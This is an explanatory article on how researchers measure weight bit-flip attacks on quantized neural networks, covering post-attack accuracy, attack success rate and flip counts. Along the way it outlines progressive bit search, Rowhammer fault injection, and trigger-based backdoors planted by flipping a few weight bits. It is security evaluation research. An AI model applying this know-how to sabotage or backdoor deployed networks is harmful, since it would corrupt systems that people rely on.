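# Measuring weight bit-flip attacks on neural networks: post-attack accuracy, attack success rate and number of flips

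## Weight bit-flip attacks and the three numbers that describe them

A trained neural network is stored in computer memory as a long list of numbers. Most of these numbers are weights, which determine how the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". A weight bit-flip attack changes a few of the bits that make up the weights from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 and leaves everything else unchanged. Afterwards, the network may fail on nearly every input, or fail only in the way the attacker chose and otherwise work as before.

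An adversarial example misleads an intact network with a slightly altered input, and a typical backdoor attack plants doctored examples in the training data. A weight attack, by contrast, happens after training and doesn't alter the training data. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* that this makes the attack hard for either the provider or the user of a network to notice.

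Researchers describe the result of a weight bit-flip attack with three numbers: the network's accuracy after the attack, the attack success rate and the number of bits flipped. To interpret them, a reader needs some knowledge of how flipping one bit changes a weight and what the attacker was trying to do.

### How a network stores a weight

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers often quantize a network before deploying it, which means rounding each weight to an integer of only a few bits. The number of bits per weight is the bit-width, commonly 8 or 4. All the weights in a layer share a step size, a real number that gives the value of one unit of the integer. In most of this literature, the step size for bit-width Q is the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1. With 8 bits, the largest weight becomes 127 or −127, and every other weight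 falls in between.

Memory holds the integer in two's complement, the ordinary computer format for signed integers. If the bits from top to bottom are v_Q, …, v_1 and the step size is Δ, then the weight w that the network computes with is

$$w = \left(-2^{Q-1}\,v_Q + \sum_{i=1}^{Q-1} 2^{i-1}\,v_i\right)\cdot \Delta$$

The lowest bit counts for one unit, the next for two, the next for four, and so on. The exception is the top bit, which counts for −128 units in an 8-bit weight and so decides the sign.

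Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an 8-bit weight stored as the integer 85. Its bits are 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit gives 11010101, which is −128 + 85 = −43. This one flip moves the weight by 128 steps, about half of its range, and reverses its sign. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change 85 to 84.

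The effect of such a jump depends on the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues also work through a toy network with 4-bit weights, two inputs and two output classes. One weight in its last layer has the integer −1 (bits 1111) and a step size of 1/7, so its real value is about −0.14. For the input (1, 1), the two outputs are 0 and −0.14, and the network picks the first class because its output is larger. Flipping that weight's top bit turns −1 into 7, which changes the outputs to 0 and 1, so the network picks the second class. Flipping any one of the other three bits instead turns −1 into −5, −3 or −2, which lowers the second output further and leaves the decision unchanged.

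The same unevenness appears in networks of realistic size. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by less than one percentage point. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to break the network, because the change can multiply the weight by an enormous factor. Results like these led researchers to treat quantized networks as the harder and more interesting target.

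This protection is incomplete because quantized networks usually keep a few small groups of parameters, such as the biases added to each channel, in a wider format. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the squared change in a network's raw outputs after a single random flip. Across six image and speech networks, this change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical 32-bit bias group as for a flip in a typical 8-bit weight group. Random flips look harmless largely because the 8-bit weights hold over 90% of the bits, so nearly all flips land there.

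Hardware faults can flip stored bits in real machines. The best known is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some rows of memory flips bits in nearby rows. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) found Rowhammer in 45.5% of the articles it counted, more than any other method. The effort an attacker needs to make each flip is separate from the flip's effect on the network.

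### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack aims to ruin the network's accuracy on all inputs. The natural floor is chance accuracy, the accuracy of guessing. When the classes are equally common, this is one divided by the number of classes, which gives 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In the standard example, the Bit-Flip Attack of 2019, Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1% with a median of 13 flips over five runs, out of 93 million bits. They did not expect to push accuracy below chance, because one altered set of weights has to misclassify images from every class, whereas an adversarial example only has to mislead the network on one image.

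At the opposite extreme, the attacker targets one input. Bai and colleagues call their version the single sample attack, and their example is someone who wants an intrusion detection system to misjudge a particular input. The attack alters only the weights that feed two output neurons, one for the correct class and one for the class the attacker wants. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images against an 8-bit ResNet-18, it succeeded every time, with 7.37 flips on average, and accuracy on the remaining images fell by 0.09 percentage points.

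Between these lie attacks on whole classes. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, built three versions. The N-to-1 version sends images of every class to one target class. The 1-to-1 version sends one source class to the target class and ignores what happens to the others. The 1-to-1 stealthy version does the same but also tries to keep the other classes right. On ImageNet they chose hens as the source and geese as the target, and attacked a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy (accuracy before any flip) of 69.23%:

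| Version of T-BFA | Attack success rate | Accuracy after the attack | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-to-1 | 99.78% | 0.23% | 32.6 |
| 1-to-1 | 100% | 32.13% | 16.7 |
| 1-to-1 stealthy | 100% | 59.48% | 27.3 |

These are averages over three runs, and the flip count of the stealthy version varied widely (a standard deviation of 16.7), but the pattern makes sense. Sparing the other classes took about ten more flips than ignoring them and kept accuracy 27 points higher. Accuracy alone can be misleading, since the N-to-1 attack's 0.23% looks like the result of an untargeted attack even though the attacker controls which class nearly every image is assigned to. Only the stealthy version is a targeted attack as Abumandour and colleagues and many others use the term, meaning that the network mispredicts specific inputs and keeps its accuracy on the rest.

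A triggered attack, also called a Trojan or backdoor attack, works on any input that carries a pattern of the attacker's choosing, typically a small square in a corner of the image. Without the pattern, the network should behave normally. The bit-flip version needs no access to training, unlike older backdoors. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced it for quantized networks and reported that 84 flips made ResNet-18 classify 92% of CIFAR-10 test images carrying the trigger as the target class. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) needed 12 flips to pass 94% on the same architecture and dataset. Bai and colleagues added a triggered samples attack, which reached 95.63% with an average of 3.4 flips on an ImageNet ResNet-18.

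That looks like a steep fall from 84, but the figure of 84 is itself uncertain. Chen and colleagues report 413 flips for TBT, with a success rate of 93.2%, also on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They attribute the high count to TBT's setting for the number of weights to alter, which is fixed in advance and was 150 in this case. A flip count is therefore hard to interpret without the attack's settings, even when the attack's name, the network and the dataset match.

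Researchers also disagree about which aim is the most dangerous. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), the conference paper from which the single sample attack developed, objected that people or detection software can easily spot an image with a trigger on it, and that T-BFA disturbs too many images to stay hidden. Both objections are reasonable if secrecy matters most. But an attack that works on one input is of little use to an attacker who wants to misdirect many, and Bai and colleagues later built a triggered attack themselves for that purpose.

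### Progressive bit search

An attacker can't feasibly find 13 damaging bits among 93 million by trial and error, because there are more than four quadrillion possible pairs alone. The Bit-Flip Attack instead uses progressive bit search, which picks one bit at a time. The attacker needs the network's weights and a small sample of inputs, called the attack set, which by default has 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. The attacker uses these to compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from those it gave before the attack. The gradient of the loss for each bit estimates how strongly the loss responds to a change in that bit. Within each layer, the search flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the loss and restores the bit. It then permanently flips whichever of these bits raised the loss most. Each new round starts from the altered network, and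 the search ends when accuracy reaches its floor or the attacker's limit on rounds is reached. Because the search is greedy, its flip count may be higher than the minimum needed to do the same damage. T-BFA uses the same procedure with a loss that rewards the target class. The Bit-Flip Attack, published in 2019, remains a common baseline, and Abumandour and colleagues compared their method with it in 2026.

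### The three measures

Post-attack accuracy (PA-ACC) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly after the flips. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, for which the attacker achieves the stated aim. The flip count (N_flip) is the number of bit flips the attack performs. Many papers also report the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the original and attacked weights. It equals the flip count unless the attack flips some bit more than once.

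According to Bai and colleagues, a better targeted or triggered attack has a higher post-attack accuracy (PA-ACC), a higher attack success rate (ASR) and a lower number of flips (N_flip). Chen and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of stealth, success rate of efficacy and flip count of efficiency.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants post-attack accuracy to be low rather than high. Success rate is either defined differently or not reported. Abumandour and colleagues define it as the share of runs that bring a network to chance accuracy, and found at least 81.5% for each of the ten models they attacked when they assumed ideal placement of the faults. Rakin and colleagues gave no success rate for the Bit-Flip Attack. They set a target accuracy, below 11% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.2% on ImageNet, and reported how many flips it took to get there. Two untargeted attacks on the same network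 with the same target accuracy can be ranked fairly simply by their number of flips.

All three numbers can vary between targeted attacks, and a method that ranks best on one can rank worst on another. Bai and colleagues compared five methods on an 8-bit VGG-16 image classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.20% on CIFAR-10. The stealthy version of T-BFA left the network with 89.83% accuracy, the highest of the five, but its success rate of 96.7% was the lowest. It used 14.53 flips, the second fewest. The single sample attack succeeded every time and needed only 7.40 flips, but it left the network with 86.06% accuracy, the third highest.

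Bai and colleagues concluded that their single sample attack was superior because it had the best success rate and flip count, with accuracy comparable to the others. The ImageNet results for an 8-bit ResNet-18 clearly support this, since the attack had the highest accuracy and the fewest flips, and no method had a higher success rate. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the conclusion holds only if 3.8 points of accuracy matter less than 3.3 points of success rate and seven flips. An attacker who needs the network to appear to work normally could reasonably disagree. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because T-BFA tried to change the predictions for a whole class of images, while the single sample attack tried to change the prediction for only one image.

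## Post-attack accuracy

To write post-attack accuracy as a formula, take n test inputs x_i with correct labels y_i, and let f(x_i; θ′) be the prediction of the network with altered weights θ′. Then

$$A' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i;\theta') = y_i\right]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The same sum with the original quantized weights gives the clean accuracy, A. Most papers report top-1 accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network ranks the right class first. Some ImageNet papers add top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right class anywhere among the first five, so its chance level is 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

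A published post-attack accuracy is often an average over many altered networks. Bai and colleagues ran their single sample attack separately on 1,000 images, producing 1,000 altered networks. For the 8-bit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they report a mean accuracy of 86.06% with a standard deviation of 3.17 points, so some of those networks were noticeably less accurate than the mean.

### Two opposite readings

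An untargeted attacker wants post-attack accuracy to fall to chance, while a targeted attacker wants it to stay unchanged. The same figure can therefore indicate success or failure, so readers can't interpret a table that omits the attacker's aim.

One of the baselines in Bai and colleagues' results is a crude targeted attack that retrains the network's last layer with no limit on the number of flips. It lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-18 from 66.77% to 15.65%. For an untargeted attack, removing about three quarters of the clean accuracy would be a partial success. The baseline sent every attacked image to the chosen class, but it was still a poor targeted attack because anyone using the network would notice the damage. The single sample attack left the same network at 66.69%, which would be a complete failure for an untargeted attack but is close to ideal for a targeted one.

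If accuracy stays high when a defence is tested against an untargeted attack, the defence has probably worked, but the same result under a targeted attack doesn't show this, because a successful targeted attack would also have left accuracy high. *DeepNcode* (2024), which proposes an encoding-based defence, covers both kinds of attack. For the attack on a single image, it defines success by whether that image ends up in the chosen class.

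### Why accuracy stops near chance

Under untargeted attacks, a ten-class image classifier's accuracy tends to level off at about 10% rather than 0%. Rakin and colleagues argued that this happens because one altered network has to classify all the images.

On a test set with ten equally common classes, a few bit flips usually don't push accuracy below about 10%, though lower accuracy is mathematically possible. If the flips raise one output so high that the network labels every image "frog", it is still right about the tenth of the images that show frogs. If the flips scramble the outputs until the prediction no longer depends on the image, the expected accuracy is also 10%. To score 0%, the network would have to mislabel every image, which it can do only if it still tells the classes apart. Shifting every output label along by one would come close, but a handful of flips is unlikely to produce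 such a network.

Other experiments fit this account. In *NeuroAttack* (2020), a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79% to around 10% after four flips and then plateaued.

The argument depends on the network having to choose from a fixed list. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reduced the accuracy of a reasoning language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 78% to 0% by flipping two bits. Accuracy probably fell to zero because a language model that writes out its answer can produce text with no valid answer, whereas an image classifier always names one of its classes and is sometimes right by chance.

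### Two definitions of chance

Chance accuracy usually means one divided by the number of classes, which is the average accuracy of random guessing whatever the mix of classes in the test set. Abumandour and colleagues define it as the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. The two definitions give the same value when the classes are equally common. Otherwise the second value is higher, so an untargeted attack reaches it sooner.

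They scored each image or speech network on 1,000 examples. They drew the CIFAR-10 examples at random, so the ten classes were not quite equal in size and chance, by their definition, was 11.2% instead of 10%. A network that ends at 11.1% has reached chance by that definition but is still above the 11% limit that Rakin and colleagues set for the same dataset. Accuracy can also fall below chance, which can happen when a broken network assigns most inputs to a class other than the most common one. In their test on a real machine, the median ResNet18 finished at 9.3%.

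The difference becomes serious when the classes are very uneven. If 90% of the medical scans in a test set are healthy, random guessing scores 50%. A ruined network that calls every scan healthy scores 90%, and one that calls every scan diseased scores 10%, although neither can tell healthy scans from diseased ones. Under the definition based on the most common class, at least the first network counts as ruined. Averaging the accuracy within each class would give 50% for both networks, which seems a better description of what happened.

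### Three ways to state the drop

Once the clean accuracy A, the post-attack accuracy A′ and the chance accuracy c are known, there are three common-sense ways to express the damage:

$$D_{\text{abs}} = A - A' \qquad D_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A - A'}{A} \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \frac{A - A'}{A - c}$$

The absolute drop is the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The relative drop is the share of the original accuracy that the network lost. The chance-corrected drop is the accuracy lost as a share of the gap between the original accuracy and chance accuracy, so 100% means the network is no better than guessing.

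All three formulas rise as A′ falls, so they give the same ranking for attacks on the same network, but they can give different rankings when the networks start from different clean accuracies. In the table below, the two ImageNet rows come from the crude retraining attack described above. The other two rows are median results from Abumandour and colleagues' attack on a real machine. In their tests, the two classes in the Visual Wake Words dataset are equally common.

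| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | After the attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.77% | 15.65% | 51.1 points | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| 4-bit VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.76% | 17.76% | 54.0 points | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 74.5 points | 77.5% | 87.8% |
| MobileNetV1, Visual Wake Words | 85.4% | 52.8% | 32.6 points | 38.2% | 92.1% |

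On ImageNet, the VGG-16 lost more percentage points, but the ResNet-18 lost a larger share of its original accuracy. Correcting for chance hardly matters there because chance accuracy is only 0.1%. It matters a great deal in the other pair, where MobileNetV1 had a far smaller absolute and relative drop than ResNet50 but ended closer to chance accuracy. Even if the attack had reduced MobileNetV1 to chance, which is 50%, its relative drop would have been only 41.5%.

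The chance-corrected drop therefore seems the best of the three measures for comparing untargeted attacks across datasets with different numbers of classes. However, it exceeds 100% when a network ends below chance, it depends on how chance is defined, which is disputed, and it becomes unstable when the clean accuracy is close to chance. For targeted attacks, which should leave accuracy far above chance, the drop in percentage points, reported with the clean accuracy, is easier to interpret.

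### The relative drop since 2019

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to use the relative accuracy drop (RAD). It measured how much harm a single flipped bit could do in 19 image classifiers, and counted a flip as damaging if RAD was above 0.1. A parameter was vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits was damaging. Between 40% and 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, depending on the network.

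With a fixed relative threshold, the accuracy loss that counts as damage depends on the network's clean accuracy. The threshold of 0.1 meant a loss of 9.9 points for one digit classifier with a clean accuracy of 99.05%, but only 5.7 points for AlexNet on ImageNet, which started at 56.52%. The choice of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary, but the main finding doesn't depend much on it. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, 46.8% of parameters were vulnerable at a threshold of 0.1 and about 40% at 0.5. For three of the ImageNet networks, the share barely changed even at 0.8, which means that most flips that cost these networks 10% of their clean accuracy cost them at least 80% of it.

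These networks stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the result shouldn't be assumed to hold for quantized networks. When Hong and colleagues tested an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, they found no parameter in which a single bit flip caused a relative accuracy drop above 0.1.

Hong and colleagues also used the relative drop for targeted attacks and required it to stay below 0.05, or 5%, which gives a rough standard for stealth. On the 8-bit VGG-16, the single sample attack of Bai and colleagues exceeds this limit with a relative drop of 7.7%, although they judged its accuracy to be comparable to that of the other methods. The stealthy version of T-BFA meets the limit on the same network, at 3.6%. The single sample attack also meets it on the 8-bit ResNet-20, at 4.3%.

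The formula is still in use, including for multiple-choice tests of language models. Galil and colleagues call it accuracy reduction, and they report that two flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.8%. This must be a relative figure, because the model's clean accuracy is only about 76%. The attack would leave an accuracy of roughly 0.15%, close to chance. They also average the relative drop after one flip, two flips and so on up to N, which gives a higher score to an attack whose first flips cause most of the loss.

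The ranking of attacks can depend on how much accuracy loss counts as success. Abumandour and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones across 24 combinations of network and memory vulnerability. Their method did best in all 24 when success meant reducing accuracy to chance, but an earlier attack called DeepHammer did better in four of them when success meant a relative loss of 10%.

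### Choosing the baseline and the test images

Quantizing a network changes its accuracy before any attack, so the measured drop in accuracy depends on whether the baseline is the floating-point network or the quantized one. The headline result of the Bit-Flip Attack uses 69.8%, the floating-point accuracy of ResNet-18, but the 8-bit network that Rakin and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 69.50%. This 0.3-point difference is negligible for an untargeted attack that reduces accuracy to 0.1%.

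The quantized network is the sensible baseline for measuring accuracy loss, since it is the one the attacker changes. For a targeted attack, using the floating-point network instead can greatly overstate the loss. The 4-bit ResNet-18 that the single sample attack left at 66.69% had lost only 0.08 points to the flips. Measured from the floating-point accuracy of 69.76%, the drop would be 3.07 points, nearly all of it due to quantization. The floating-point baseline can also understate the loss, because quantization with retraining sometimes raises accuracy. One of Rakin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks went from 93.10% to 93.60% at 8 bits, so an attack that lowered its accuracy by half a point would appear to have no effect.

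Accuracy measured on the attack set may overstate the damage on other images, because the attacker picks the bits that do the most damage on that set. Rakin and colleagues drew their attack set from the test set and left it in when they measured accuracy, arguing that it was too small to matter. This is right for their purpose, since the 128 images make up only 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If the network got all of them wrong and scored 10% on the rest, the reported accuracy would be 9.87%.

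The overlap would matter much more in a test set of 1,000 images, or in measurements on a single class. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. For T-BFA's attacks on one source class, *DeepNcode* describes splitting that class's images into two sets and using only one to find the bits, which leaves the other for measuring the attack on images the search did not use.

When Abumandour and colleagues ran the Bit-Flip Attack on their own ResNet50 and MobileNetV1 networks, the search stopped because accuracy on the attack set had reached chance. Accuracy on the evaluation examples was still 13.0% for ResNet50, where chance is 11.2%, and 50.3% for MobileNetV1, where chance is 50%. With 1,000 examples, the difference is 18 images for ResNet50 and only three for MobileNetV1, which is too few to mean much.

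### Damage hidden in one class

Overall accuracy is an average over classes. If class j makes up a share p_j of the test set and the network classifies a fraction a_j of it correctly, then

$$A = \sum_{j} p_j\,a_j$$

and losing class j entirely costs p_j · a_j. Take ten balanced classes, each with an accuracy of 93%. If an attack makes the network wrong on every image of one class and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by 9.3 points to 83.7%, a tenth of what it was. The relative drop is exactly 0.1, which does not exceed Hong and colleagues' threshold for damage.

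With 1,000 classes, losing one class barely changes overall accuracy. A class with 70% accuracy contributes 0.07 points to the ImageNet average, less than the rounding in many tables. If all classes were equally accurate, an attack could reduce the accuracy of 49 of them to zero and still keep the relative drop in overall accuracy below 0.05. This helps a targeted attacker avoid detection by anyone who relies on overall accuracy. Rakin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads stop signs as high speed limit signs and handles all other signs correctly.

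The average can also hide how much a targeted attack harms classes other than its target. The stealthy T-BFA attack that made ResNet-18 classify hens as geese lowered the model's overall accuracy to about 59%, roughly ten percentage points below its clean accuracy. Misclassified hens can account for at most 0.1 of those points, so nearly all the loss came from classes that the attack was meant to leave unaffected.

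Chance-level accuracy after an attack can hide a class that the network still classifies correctly. Ten per cent on CIFAR-10 may mean that the network gets a tenth of every class right, or that it gets one class entirely right and the other nine entirely wrong. Rakin and colleagues note in the T-BFA paper that their earlier untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy but fails to degrade a particular class of the attacker's choosing. This would happen, for example, if the network predicted the same class for every input and that class was the one the attacker wanted to degrade. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy for each class to see whether a few classes dominated the predictions. Reporting the lowest and highest class accuracies beside the average would show whether an attack had affected classes unevenly.

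## Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Some researchers count each complete attack, with its own flips and altered network, as one attempt, while others count each image given to a network that the attacker has already altered.

| Attack | What counts as a success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample attack | The chosen image goes to the chosen class | 1,000 separate attacks, each on one image |
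| T-BFA, both 1-to-1 versions | An image of the source class goes to the target class | Source-class images kept out of the bit search |
| T-BFA, N-to-1 version | A test image goes to the target class | All test images |
| TBT, ProFlip, triggered samples attack | A test image with the trigger goes to the target class | Test images with the trigger |
| Untargeted attack of Abumandour and colleagues | A run brings the network to chance accuracy | 1,000 runs per image or speech network, 200 per language model |

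A 95% success rate for the single sample attack means that 50 of the 1,000 attacks failed. For a triggered attack, it means that one set of flips made the network classify 95% of triggered images as the target class, and an attacker whose first image fails can try another.

Tables often put these quantities in one column. In the T-BFA paper, Rakin and colleagues list a success rate of 100% for their untargeted Bit-Flip Attack. That attack has no target class, so the figure can't be the share of images sent to one. It can't be the share of images misclassified either, since the network still got 10.27% of them right, so it presumably means that accuracy fell to chance. The same column lists 100% for an older method, the fault sneaking attack, and that figure is based on 16 images.

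### Rates over separate attacks

Bai and colleagues ran 1,000 single-sample attacks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, they used each of the ten classes as the target for 100 images from the other nine. On ImageNet, they picked 50 target classes and attacked 20 images for each.

One attack could include many searches. If a search failed, the method put less weight on preserving accuracy and searched again, up to eight times, then doubled the limit on flips and started over. Counting all this as one attack is reasonable, because an attacker can finish these calculations before changing any bit in the victim's memory. However, a difficult image then tends to show up as extra flips or lost accuracy rather than as a failure. When Bai and colleagues fixed both the weighting and the flip limit, with the limit set at 20, the success rate fell below 100% once the weight on accuracy was high enough.

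Bai and colleagues also ran the stealthy version of T-BFA on the same 1,000 images. It succeeded 79.3% of the time on an 8-bit ResNet-18 with ImageNet, whereas Rakin and colleagues had reported 100% for the same version, architecture, bit-width and dataset. The 100% comes from a single pair of classes, hens and geese, out of nearly a million possible ordered pairs, and two kinds of bird may be easy to confuse. The settings probably also differed, since the attack left the network with 68.71% accuracy in Bai and colleagues' tests and 59.48% in Rakin and colleagues' tests.

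For an untargeted attack, the success rate depends on how many flips a run may use. Abumandour and colleagues allowed 32 for image and speech networks and 64 for language models, and counted a run as successful if accuracy reached chance at any point within that limit. Raising the limit can't lower this rate, and it gives a network whose accuracy hovers just above chance more opportunities to dip below it. When they compared their method with earlier attacks, they instead counted the runs that were at chance after their last flip. Under this rule, a run that reaches chance still fails if a later flip pushes accuracy slightly back up.

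The natural baseline for attack success rate is random flipping, which sometimes succeeds. Flips spread at random over all the stored parameters reduced DS-CNN, a small speech network, to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. For the four language models, the figure was at most 12.5%. An untargeted success rate of 40% would therefore be impressive on most of the networks tested, but not on DS-CNN.

### The floor for triggered attacks

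Let x_i* be test image i with the trigger added, t the target class and θ′ the altered weights. Bai and colleagues score a triggered attack on all n test images:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{*};\theta') = t\right]$$

The sum includes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "frog", a picture of a frog that the network correctly labels "frog" counts as a success for the attacker.

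This gives the measure a floor well above zero on CIFAR-10. An unaltered, accurate network that ignores the trigger labels about a tenth of the test images "frog", because about a tenth of them show frogs, so it scores about 10%. The average over all ten target classes is exactly 10% for any network that ignores the trigger, however accurate, because every image gets exactly one label and the ten shares add up to 100%. On ImageNet the floor is about 0.1%. One of Bai and colleagues' baselines, which retrains the last layer, scored 0.05% against a 4-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet after an average of 706 flips, which is no better than a network that ignores the trigger.

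Leaving out the target class removes most of the problem:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq t}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{*};\theta') = t\right]}{\text{number of images with } y_i \neq t}$$

Readers can estimate the corrected rate from a published one. If the target class makes up a share p of the test set, and the altered network sends a share h of that class's triggered images to the target, then

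$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = p\,h + (1-p)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{other}}$$

Since the trigger pushes images towards the target class, h should usually be close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the corrected rate is then about (ASR_all − 0.1)/0.9. This correction is larger for weaker attacks. It lowers the triggered samples attack's rate on an 8-bit ResNet-20 only from 96.06% to 95.6%, but it lowers TBT's rate on an 8-bit VGG-16 from 47.65% to about 41.8%.

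The corrected rate starts slightly above zero because even an unaltered network misclassifies some images into the target class. The unaltered ResNet-20 has a clean accuracy of 92.16%, so it misclassifies 784 of the 10,000 test images. On average, 78 of these mistakes fall into each target class, out of 9,000 images from other classes, so the corrected rate starts at about 0.9%.

Other papers define attack success rate less explicitly. In the TBT paper, Rakin and colleagues measure the percentage of test samples that are classified as the target class because of the trigger, and don't mention excluding samples that already belong to that class. Chen and colleagues count inputs that the network "mispredicts" as the target class, which, taken literally, excludes images that belong to it.

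### What the trigger does without any flips

All this assumes that the trigger has no effect on the unaltered network. This assumption can be badly wrong, because the attacker usually optimizes the trigger as well as the flips. Chen and colleagues measured the success rate of ProFlip's triggers before flipping any bits, on datasets including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in ten classes.

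| Network and dataset | Trigger alone | Trigger and flips | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50.96% | 97.9% | 12 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.63% | 94.8% | 16 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 83.46% | 94.5% | 20 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 44.22% | 94.3% | 15 |

On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the 16 flips raised the attack success rate by only about ten points. A reader who assumed a starting rate of 10% would think they raised it by 85. The trigger alone also achieves a higher rate as it gets larger. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a trigger covering 6.25% of the image had a success rate of 25.65% without any flips, and one covering 11.82% had a rate of 66.3%.

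With a trigger of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, Bai and colleagues' triggered samples attack reached a 99.99% success rate with an average of 0.1 flips over ten target classes. That is one flip in total, so nine of the ten networks were unaltered. This is an adversarial example attack, and its success rate is almost no evidence of how vulnerable the weights are. The success rate of the trigger alone seems the right baseline for any triggered attack, and it is easy to measure. It also matters how many images the attacked network assigns to the target class without the trigger, because a ruined network that gives every image the target label also scores 100%.

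### Sampling error

A published success rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

When every attempt succeeds, the calculation is short. If the true rate is r, the probability of n successes in n independent attempts is r^n. Setting this to 5% gives a lower limit on r of

$$r = 0.05^{1/n} \approx 1 - \frac{3}{n}$$

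The single sample attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, which gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of about 99.7% on its success rate, so its true failure rate could still be three per thousand. The fault sneaking attack's 100% was measured on 16 images, so its lower limit is only 83%.

When some attempts fail, the Wilson interval is a good choice, and Abumandour and colleagues use it. If p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96, the interval runs between

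$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Suppose an attack on one ImageNet class causes the network to classify 40 of the class's 50 validation images as the target class. The attack success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If the attacker uses half of the images to choose which bits to flip, 20 successes among the other 25 give a wider interval of about 61% to 91%.

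Abumandour and colleagues' lowest attack success rate under ideal placement was 81.5%, measured over 200 runs on a language model, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 86%. Their rate for ResNet50 was 89.8% over 1,000 runs, and the larger number of runs narrows the interval to 88% to 92%.

Small differences between attacks could often be due to chance. On the 8-bit ResNet-20, Bai and colleagues report 100% for the single sample attack and 99.8% for the gradient descent attack, an older method that they adapted to quantized networks. That difference is two images in 1,000, which could easily be luck. On the 8-bit VGG-16, T-BFA failed on 33 images, a success rate of 96.7%. Its interval of 95.4% to 97.6% is well below the single sample attack's 100%.

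These intervals assume independent attempts. This is roughly true of separate attacks, though attacks that share a target class may succeed or fail together. It is much less true of 10,000 images given to one altered network. The interval around a rate of 92% is then only about half a point either way, but it describes how that network would treat more images of the same kind. A second attack, with another target class or attack set, could have a success rate far outside it. In ProFlip, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 97.9%, 96.5% and 94% in different experiments with the same target class, network, dataset and trigger area, each time with 12 flips. Small changes in settings may explain some of the spread, but sampling error on a large test set can't account for a gap of four points.

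### Images used in the search and images held out

Like the loss of accuracy, the success rate may be higher on the attack set than on new images. The rate on new images is the one that matters if the attacker wants to misdirect future inputs.

For the two 1-to-1 versions of T-BFA, Rakin and colleagues used 500 of the source class's 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to find the bits and measured the success rate on the other 500. On ImageNet, they split the class's 50 images into 25 and 25. For the stealthy version, they also used an equal number of images from other classes in the search, to keep the network's predictions on those classes correct. For the N-to-1 version, they searched with 128 CIFAR-10 images or 50 ImageNet images and measured the success rate on the whole test set, including the images used in the search.

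The ImageNet rates are therefore very coarse, since each image accounts for four percentage points. For MobileNetV2, the paper reports a success rate of 98.67% with a standard deviation of 1.89 over three runs, which matches two runs of 25 out of 25 and one of 24 out of 25. The 100% for ResNet-18 means that the model classified all 25 held-out hens as geese in each of the three runs. The formula above gives a lower limit of 89% for 25 successes out of 25, and repeating the attack on the same 25 images would not increase the sample size.

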